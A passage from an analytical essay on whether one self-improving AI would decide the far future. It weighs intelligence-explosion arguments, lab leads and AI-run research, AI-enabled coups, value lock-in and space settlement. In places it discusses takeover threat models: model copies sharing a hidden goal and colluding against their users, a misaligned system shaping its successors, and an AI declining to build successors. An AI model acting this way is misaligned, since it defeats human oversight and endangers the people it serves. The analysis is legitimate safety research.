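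The level at which AI progress levels off matters more for the premise than whether it levels off at all. Neural networks may have a limit well below what other designs could achieve, and training data may be missing for some skills. The premise would be false if progress stopped slightly above human ability, but a limit far above that would come too late to prevent a rapid step to superintelligence.

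Progress might also accelerate only in some fields. An AI can quickly learn whether a program works by running it, but much of biology depends on slow and expensive experiments. A system might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and at making AI more efficient but not yet be a superintelligence, because its biological research would still be improving slowly.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that AI systems may have a reason to avoid building more capable successors. They could not be sure that a successor would share their goals, just as humans cannot be sure that advanced AI will share theirs. In the Gandhi argument, Yudkowsky and colleagues assumed that a system could foresee the effects of changing itself. Without that ability, a system that cares about its goals might prefer to stay as it is. This would matter only if the system had goals of its own and could refuse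 the work. The equivalent risk to humans has not stopped companies from trying to build more capable AI.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given nearly enough evidence for it. Their claim requires very fast growth that continues while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the rapid growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in the projection he cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

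Thorstad finds the main philosophical arguments too weak to support a forecast of sharp acceleration. David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he pointed to Alan Turing, who Chalmers thought differed only slightly from an average person but designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

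Bostrom argued that AI would be easy to improve once it reached human level, for example by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that more data would help, but notes that humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent.

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

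The best reply is that the feedback model already accounts for this difficulty through β. Thorstad's semiconductor example even shows how research labour could outpace it. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Chip capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If each doubling of capacity had itself doubled research effort, as the model assumes for AI, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The ratio may be much lower for AI software, but declining productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion.

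Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This is a good objection to infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still produce a decade of ordinary progress every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes that pace as dangerous even without further acceleration.

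Another of his objections is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. These comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating means that those odds are growing exponentially. Neither scale measures how much better a system has become at AI research, and the premise depends on that.

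Thorstad is right to be suspicious of long extrapolations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that measuring a short stretch of a growth curve cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. But the premise requires only one large step in a short time, not decades of accelerating growth. The defenders Thorstad cites often have in mind a machine two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human. His objections make a step of that size uncertain, but they do not show that it is very unlikely.

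### Why Intel did not take off

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, has used Intel as a counterexample. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones, and faster computers allow better simulations and take over more of the design work. Naam argues that Intel was already a self-improving system with abilities far beyond those of any one person. It improved its chips this way for decades without runaway growth.

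Chan and colleagues accept that better chips help engineers design better chips, but they answer that AI may contribute more to its next generation. Intel's computers ran simulations and calculations, but people still had to decide what to build and solve most of the design problems, so making the computers twice as fast did not give the company twice as many engineers. If AI can replace researchers, making it twice as efficient will be roughly like doubling the number of researchers. Companies can also use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips have to be made in a factory first.

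Naam's example is still useful as a warning about partial automation. A company can use its own technology at every stage of research and make only steady progress, because the work left to humans limits the pace. The example also casts some doubt on the ratio of five for semiconductors. If Intel's computers greatly helped its engineers, total research effort grew more than the spending figures suggest, and the true ratio was lower.

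### How fast AI research effort would grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how quickly research effort would grow once AI systems did as much research as all human researchers. They measure AI effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. If current trends continue until then, they expect AI effort to grow at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5%.

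The figure combines two trends. AI systems of a given ability are becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words). By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, 500 times less. The computing power available for running AI is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25. If human and AI effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end.

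MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a minimum because it assumes that developers use all the improvements to run more copies, when smarter models might increase research effort by more. The estimate also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements triple efficiency each year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

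At λ = 0.5, 25 times as much research labour makes progress only five times as fast. The trends may also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the combined effect of larger training runs and better algorithms to grow about fivefold a year over the coming decade, compared with at least tenfold before. If the cost of running AI also fell at that lower rate, research effort would grow about twelvefold a year.

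These figures exclude any effect of AI speeding up AI research. They come from trends that existed when people did most of the work, so they show how large the AI workforce could become even without a self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched human experts at today's running costs, the chips of one leading company could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

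### What the measurements show so far

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with people giving only high-level supervision, and Chan and colleagues give the figure for March as 1%. These are Anthropic's own numbers, and its models made the ratings. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done.

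Evidence about speed is harder to interpret. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and more code does not necessarily mean better research. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, the AI tools of the time made experienced programmers slower.

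AI is also getting better at deciding what research to do. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity figures to test whether progress is already self-sustaining. They measure models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Making software about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by roughly one point. So if λ/β is 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

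Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had made no difference to productivity at first and later raised it fourfold, the gain would average 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. The authors conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

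This result depends heavily on the assumed ratio. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But the 9% estimate is probably too high. Anthropic's staff may have overstated the fourfold gain, and research speeds up by less than staff productivity if experiments take up much of the time. The assumed ratio could also be too high. If total research effort is growing faster than older data suggest, AI companies are getting less progress from each increase in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

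The average since early 2025 may also be lower than the current effect. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, though some of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not entirely independent. Two members of Cunningham's group wrote in the METR note that many things could make an acceleration fade, but that the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming. They could not rule out rapid acceleration that continues for some time.

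### Less time to correct mistakes

If progress accelerated sharply, people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

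Some safety work could speed up along with AI research, but elections, laws and human discussion would be much harder to accelerate. A misaligned system might also influence the design of its successors before anyone discovered the problem. The first systems to reach human ability would then matter much more than in a slow transition, as the bottleneck claim requires.

But rapid progress could involve many systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that many AI agents, people and automated tests can take part in the same research, so self-improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself. Several companies could accelerate at once. Whether one of them would end up in control depends partly on how far ahead it was at the start.

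## Whether one system would end up in control

The third premise is that even if several companies accelerated together and kept one another in check for a time, the leader would pull so far ahead that it could rule as a singleton. For this to happen, the leader's head start must be long compared with the time its capability takes to double, and the leader must be able to turn its advantage into control over everyone else.

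### How a lead in time becomes an advantage

Suppose two projects improve along the same path, one L months behind the other. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. Capability here means something countable, such as the amount of research a project can do in a day.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
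| Seven weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| Four months | 1.26-fold | 1.6-fold | 16-fold |
| One year | 2-fold | 4-fold | 4,096-fold |

A four-month lead is a bigger advantage when progress is faster, so an acceleration widens the capability gap between two projects even if the follower stays exactly four months behind. In the feedback model with λ = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the leader is 1.6 times as capable as its rival when it completes its first doubling and 4.4 times as capable when it completes its tenth. At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the ratio falls to 1.07 by the tenth.

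That model measures software efficiency, so a rival with 4.4 times as many chips could still do as much AI work as the leader. Followers can also shorten the leader's head start by reading its papers, hiring its staff or stealing its software. The leader can lengthen it by keeping its best system secret and using it only for its own research.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the second condition a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technology and other strengths that would allow a project to dominate the world completely. He thought that one project would probably gain such an advantage if the step to superintelligence took hours or days, because competitors are rarely that close to each other. If the step took decades, others would have time to catch up. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

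A power may also have a large advantage and not use it to take over. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not make itself a world government. Bostrom considered this case and suggested that a human government might hold back because it dislikes risk, respects moral rules or cannot agree internally on what to do. He expected an AI to have fewer of these restraints, though that depends on how its makers train it.

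### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this premise in late 2008, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias, and met for a live debate in 2011 (LessWrong Wiki, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local explosion in capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that one AI would, within weeks or hours, become far more intelligent than anything else around. Hanson also expected machines to speed up growth greatly, but he thought it would be spread over an economy whose members trade parts and ideas.

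Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past events to compare AI with. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky complained that grouping self-improving AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry came close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson replied that his categories came from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had tested over decades.

Hanson's comparison shows that the dispute depends on how much others can copy from the leader. When farming spread, he said, about half the change came from farmers taking over land, and the rest from neighbours who copied and intermarried with them. Early humans displaced their rivals much more completely, because the rivals could copy very little. Hanson therefore expected growth from AI to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those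 between farmers and their neighbours.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it very hard to share knowledge and improvements. If two AIs with the same source code each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, they in effect think in different languages. Different designs make the problem much worse. In 2008, a researcher writing a new AI program could obtain raw data from others but almost never anything that another program had learned. An AI could therefore improve its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement. He wrote that "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread" as long as projects had incompatible designs.

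Hanson answered that academic researchers use incompatible designs because they want to publish papers, while companies selling software try hard to match standards. New technologies usually appear in many forms and then converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. He wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups sharing enough standards."

This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning the vast stock of facts, habits and methods people have accumulated. He compared a mind to New York, which is badly laid out in many ways. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the number of people and the things they do. Yudkowsky thought the design of the mind was more important. He pointed out that chimpanzees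 have nearly the same brain areas as humans, yet they don't outperform humans in any branch of science by knowing more of the relevant facts. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into intelligence.

Sharing matters so much because a faster rate of growth can overcome almost any disadvantage in size. Suppose a project starts a thousand times smaller than its rivals but doubles every month while they double every year. It catches up in about eleven months, but only if it keeps the method behind its faster growth to itself for all of that time. If its rivals can buy or copy the method after three months, the project is still more than a hundred times smaller than they are.

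### How much growth a takeover would need

Hanson also asked how far a single AI would have to grow. He measured capability by something like economic output, so an AI strong enough to take over the world would need roughly the capacity of ten billion humans. An AI that starts with the capacity of one human needs about 33 doublings to reach that level. At one doubling a month, this would take almost three years. A rival four months behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's capacity at the end.

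A project might not need to match the whole economy if it found a weapon with no defence. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build almost anything from individual atoms, after improving a hundredfold to a millionfold beyond a critical point. If a rival were four months behind, the AI would have to double every 18 days to improve a hundredfold before the rival reached that point, and about every six days to improve a millionfold. His scenario therefore needs either very fast growth or a lead much longer than four months.

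The rest of the world might also respond. Yudkowsky allowed that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has happened before.

### What has counted for and against each side

Yudkowsky was right to expect general systems. He doubted that developers could match people at a job like biology research without building something that could learn many other jobs. He compared a narrow human-level AI to an economy that can manufacture toasters and nothing else. Today's leading models write code, translate and answer questions about biology. Longterm Wiki quotes his later claim that Hanson's view did not allow for a system like GPT-3. Hanson had also expected people to upload human brains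 before they built AI by other means, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading.

But these general systems depend on enormous amounts of content, as Hanson predicted. Developers train them on much of what people have written, so the systems inherit what Hanson called the "vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky also expected a large pool of online data to play a part, but only after a small group of programmers had started teaching the AI. Large companies with thousands of staff now lead the field.

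Ideas have also spread between AI projects more easily than Yudkowsky's argument assumed. Most leading language models use versions of one architecture, the transformer, and developers can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Yudkowsky had said his prediction about local growth would hold unless the incompatibility between projects changed drastically, and much of that incompatibility has disappeared. Companies still keep their newest methods and trained models secret, so AI development is not the open market that Hanson described either.

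Longterm Wiki cites an analysis that gives Hanson a slight edge on specific predictions, while Yudkowsky considers the record strongly in his own favour. Neither assessment settles the premise, because the explosion they were arguing about has not happened. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team begins with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The starting point now is a company with a large share of the world's chips, and it is much easier to believe that such a company could outgrow the world. Hanson's best objection is therefore weaker today, even though he was right about who would build advanced AI.

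### Specialised services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative he called "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might design circuits, another might translate contracts, and others would develop and test new services. Better development services would produce better services of every kind, including their own replacements, so AI would still be improving AI. But the improvement would be spread across many separate systems, and people would choose what to develop. The collection could surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work without containing any system with long-term goals of its own.

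Yudkowsky's point about toasters is an objection to this picture, since it may be easier to build one general system than thousands of narrow ones. Drexler answers that a general ability to learn does not require an agent with general goals. Developers could use the same learning methods to produce many systems and give each one a task with a clear end. Companies now build general models and sell them as services, and many customers give them short, limited tasks. But customers also pay for agents that work for longer without supervision, and a company that insisted on narrow services might lose business to one that did not.

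Even if Drexler is right, one group could still end up in control. A company that owned the best services for developing AI, and stopped selling them to others, could improve its services faster than anyone else without building a power-seeking agent.

### How close the competitors are

So far the race has been close. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

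At present rates of progress, these gaps would not give anyone enough of an advantage to dominate the world. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a seven-week lead makes a company's software about 16% more efficient than its rival's, and a four-month lead makes it about 44% more efficient.

If growth accelerated, the same gaps could be decisive. A seven-week lead would give a threefold advantage if doublings were monthly and a 128-fold advantage if they were weekly. Because the lead changes often, it would be hard to predict which company would be in front when the acceleration began, but that company would have a head start and could still win.

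The rankings also cover only systems that outsiders can test. A company might have something much better that it uses internally. Competitors may be close behind partly because the leaders sell access, which lets others study their models and train on the answers. A leader that expected an explosion would have a reason to stop selling access, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for chips. Secrecy would therefore help most if the acceleration was short and relied mainly on software.

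The close race is still evidence against one version of the premise, in which advanced AI depends on a secret that only one team understands. If that were true, a single company would probably stay far ahead for longer. The evidence suggests that several companies would enter an acceleration within months of each other. The outcome would then depend on how quickly capability doubles and how easily improvements leak.

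### What "one AI" can mean

People who say that one AI will control the future may mean one model, many copies of one model, or one group of people that controls AI. The bottleneck claim fits the first case best. If a single system makes the important decisions according to its own goals, those goals largely determine what happens, and aligning it is the obvious task.

Many copies of one model need not form a single decision-maker. A company can run a million copies for different customers, and one copy may help a firm prepare a bid while another helps its competitor. If the copies follow their users' instructions, their influence is divided among those users. But the copies share any faults their training gave them. If training produced a hidden goal, every copy might have it, and copies that could recognise one another might cooperate against the people they work for, acting much like one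 system.

A group of people can also hold power through AI that has no ambitions, perhaps using several models from different companies. One group would then control the future even though no AI was in charge.

### How people could use AI to take control

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn others. AI that could do these jobs would remove much of that protection. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might command systems that plan operations, control drones, monitor opponents and run the administration. If the systems followed orders reliably, nobody else would need to cooperate. Making AI do what its operators intend would not prevent such a coup and could make it easier, unless the systems were also designed to refuse illegal orders.

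A country could become dominant without a coup or a war by growing faster than the rest. Suppose it starts with a fifth of world output and uses AI and robots to double its economy every year, while all other countries grow by 3% a year. It would produce 90% of the world's output in less than six years. Other governments would see this coming and could try to buy or copy the technology, cut off supplies of chips or threaten an attack. Producing most of the world's output also wouldn't in itself give the country control over the others. But it could spend far more on weapons than all of them together, which would bring it close to a decisive strategic advantage.

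To make such a takeover by people less likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. If such measures can work, whether one group ends up in control depends partly on policy, and governments could still prevent the outcome the premise describes.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests that the speed of progress also matters. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan how to use it for their own ends. If progress was very slow, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, some people might realise that controlling superintelligence would be valuable, and make plans, before institutions could respond. She thinks progress so far has been at this intermediate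 speed. Her argument implies that a coup does not require progress as fast as in Yudkowsky's scenario, since the plotters only have to move faster than their own government.

In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. As a group, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned, power-seeking AI as a priority. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Hutchinson suspects that part of the shift in opinion has social causes, such as alarm about American politics and the appeal of a cause that people outside longtermism also support.

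Even a well-intentioned project would raise the problem of who is in control. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that would act on what humanity would want after reflection, and he said that its programmers must not impose their own values. Hanson replied that many people would still see any attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky compared this to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But outsiders might be unable to check what such a project had built, so their governments could have reason to resist it even if its aims were as he described.

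### If many AIs compete

If no one gains control, competition will shape the future. Hanson argued that some strategies for surviving and spreading would then dominate, whatever anyone had intended. He thought theorists could use this to predict what future beings will want, such as how willing they will be to take risks.

The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed with him about that example. Shulman expected competition to favour beings that value each extra share of the universe equally. Such a being would accept a 1% chance of conquering everything as readily as a peaceful division that guaranteed it 1%. Hanson replied that a lineage (a being together with its copies and descendants) has to survive a very long series of gambles. Suppose it repeatedly takes a 50/50 bet that either doubles its resources or removes 60% of them. Each bet raises its expected resources by 20%, but one win and one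 loss leave it with only 80% of what it had. Nearly all lineages that keep accepting such bets will shrink, so Hanson expected survivors to be cautious about risks to the whole lineage.

If Hanson is right, rival powers will have a strong reason to avoid all-out war, and a world of many AIs could be fairly stable, whereas if Shulman is right, any of them might gamble on conquest. But selection takes many generations to shape attitudes to risk, so the first powerful AIs will have the attitudes that their training and their owners give them. A war for control may be most likely in those early years.

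Competition between AIs would not necessarily protect humans. Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs freely traded improvements with one another, people could not install those improvements in their own brains. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. If machines thought thousands of times faster than people, it would rarely be worthwhile for them to explain a problem to a human and wait for the answer. People might keep a good position through property, laws or the AIs' concern for them, but not through their labour.

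If no single system ended up in control, the future would depend on how the many systems behaved towards one another and on the rules they lived under. Aligning one of them would help only as far as it could influence or restrain the others. A singleton might still emerge later, because competing powers could agree to merge or create a common government to prevent war. The terms would reflect the bargaining power of everyone involved, including any people who still had some.

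## Whether early choices would last

The fourth premise is that the choices of a system that took control of the world would last far longer than a thousand years, although very few human choices have. If the system lost control after a thousand years, it would have governed only a millionth of a future that lasts a billion years.

### Why most influence fades

The arithmetic that shows civilisation's in-between state is unlikely to last also applies to constitutions. A constitution with a 1% chance of falling each century has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. The table gives the chance of survival at this and other levels of risk.

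| Risk per century | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If a constitution had a 1% chance of being replaced each century, it would last 10,000 years on average. The people who wrote it could expect to influence one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. Longtermists call the argument that early influence fades in this way the "wash out" objection. Many of those who accept it make an exception for extinction, which looks permanent, and conclude that the only way to help the far future is to prevent human extinction.

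In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill disputes the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. On those figures, extinction would have only about a 25% chance of leaving the region empty. If the replacements would be as good as humans, preventing extinction would then be worth about a quarter of what it first seemed.

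The objection also weakens the far-future case for preventing an AI takeover. A misaligned AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the far future must believe that the AI's civilisation would be predictably worse than a human one, and that the difference would last. Supporters of the bottleneck claim therefore can't accept that only extinction has lasting effects.

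### How advanced AI could stop the fading

The arithmetic above assumes that the risk stays constant. MacAskill's essay compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how human institutions might become fixed in a similar way. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that an institution built on such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

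An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changing it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. People in power often reason the same way. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Even a well-meaning government might think it reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists will one day replace it.

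People's goals change as they age, go hungry, try to fit in or hear new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that this flexibility probably helped our ancestors reproduce, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could make those goals much less flexible. But an AI must keep learning in order to act competently. If its values are bound up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them.

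Storing the original values is the easier part. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all. Computers can correct errors during calculations in a similar way, and the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

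To limit drift, the institution could keep an unchanged copy of its original AI and restart it for difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The restarted copy would still have to learn how the world had changed, and its verdict might depend on the order in which it received the facts. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them debate the case. For long tasks, copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more.

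If certain arguments kept changing the systems' views, the institution could ban those arguments or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. An institution that allowed free inquiry might not keep its values. Such institutions might also all eventually reach similar conclusions, wherever they started, in which case the first system's values would matter much less. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about preserving many different values would then hold only for institutions that restricted inquiry.

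### Rulers and enforcers who need not die

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime might have lasted indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

Longer lives alone may not keep dictators in power much longer, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that eliminating ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Dictators mostly lose power for other reasons, including coups and revolts, so loyal enforcers may protect a regime better than an immortal ruler would.

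AI could provide those enforcers. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost would be $117 trillion at the slower rate and $2.3 trillion at the faster one. The lower figure is less than the world now spends on its armed forces. A regime might not need the surveillance, though. In *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that includes his essay, MacAskill points out that rulers who could choose the preferences of new citizens, human or artificial, could create a population that approved of them.

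An institution of this kind would need aligned AI, but human-level systems would be enough. It could spend years testing them if it was powerful enough to forbid faster, less reliable rivals. A government might therefore be able to lock in its constitution before anyone built a superintelligence. The decisive choice would then come before the self-improving system that, according to the bottleneck claim, determines the value of the far future.

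### From a short reign to a permanent one

A regime doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the regime has a 5% chance of falling in each of these periods. Because the periods keep doubling in length, it needs to survive only 27 of them to last more than a billion years, and it has a 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, chance of doing so. If the risk instead started at 5% and halved each period, the regime would have about a 90% chance of never falling. In general, the chance of lasting until time T is e^(−H), where H is the risk per year added up over all the years until T. As with Bostrom's in-between period, the regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the risk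 falls fast enough that its total over all future years is finite.

This makes permanent rule look easier than the first table suggests, but the 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends on each generation of leaders wanting the same things as the last. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lasting institutions are feasible, and say much less about how likely they are. Their strongest conclusion assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they are more confident that a stagnant society on Earth could last for millions. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as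 one of the weakest points of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Rulers have practical reasons to take the first steps toward lasting rule. If AI packed a century of events into a decade, leaders might need much more stable institutions just to stay alive and in office. Once they had the surveillance and the loyal machines, they could extend their rule with little extra effort.

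### Settling space

Expansion into space could make early choices permanent even if nobody ruled the whole world. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy, at close to the speed of light, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. But one minute of the sun's output would cover the world's present energy use for nearly 40 million years, so a civilisation would have to build a vast array of solar collectors in space before it could launch such a fleet quickly.

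The race to launch would favour whoever was strongest at the time. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers two groups from the same species competing to settle the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Stone worries that one superpower could start settling other star systems while everyone else had almost no say. A rival could threaten nuclear war to get a share, but the threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would destroy the rival too.

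For an early lead to last, the settlers must also be able to keep what they take. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years, and the defender would probably see them coming. The attacker would know only where its targets had been years earlier, so the defender could protect them by moving them at random. The defender could also surround the system with dust, because hitting even a speck at near light speed causes a powerful explosion. As a last resort, it could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

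Some weapons might make this defence useless. Stone has listed dangers that spread by themselves or have unlimited range. A self-copying machine that consumed everything in its path would not need a supply line, and an attacker that wanted only destruction would not need to capture anything intact. Even if borders never moved, things inside them could still change. MacAskill notes that ideas could spread between systems and owners could give away or trade what they held.

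Early choices might also not last because later probes could overtake earlier ones. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive there more than 22,000 years before one that left at the same time but travelled at 99%. A rival could therefore spend 20,000 years developing the faster probe and still arrive first. For a star ten light-years away, the rival would have to launch within about a month of the slower probe. The first settlers would probably keep the nearest stars, but distant galaxies would remain open to rivals until physics or collisions with dust prevented probes from going any faster.

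Once probes reached that limit, every group in a race would have to launch immediately or lose. This might happen long before anyone had worked out what to do with a galaxy. But MacAskill suggests that the probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for instructions. The senders could then claim a galaxy first and decide how to use it later, if they still existed and the probes still obeyed them.

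### Futures that nobody chooses

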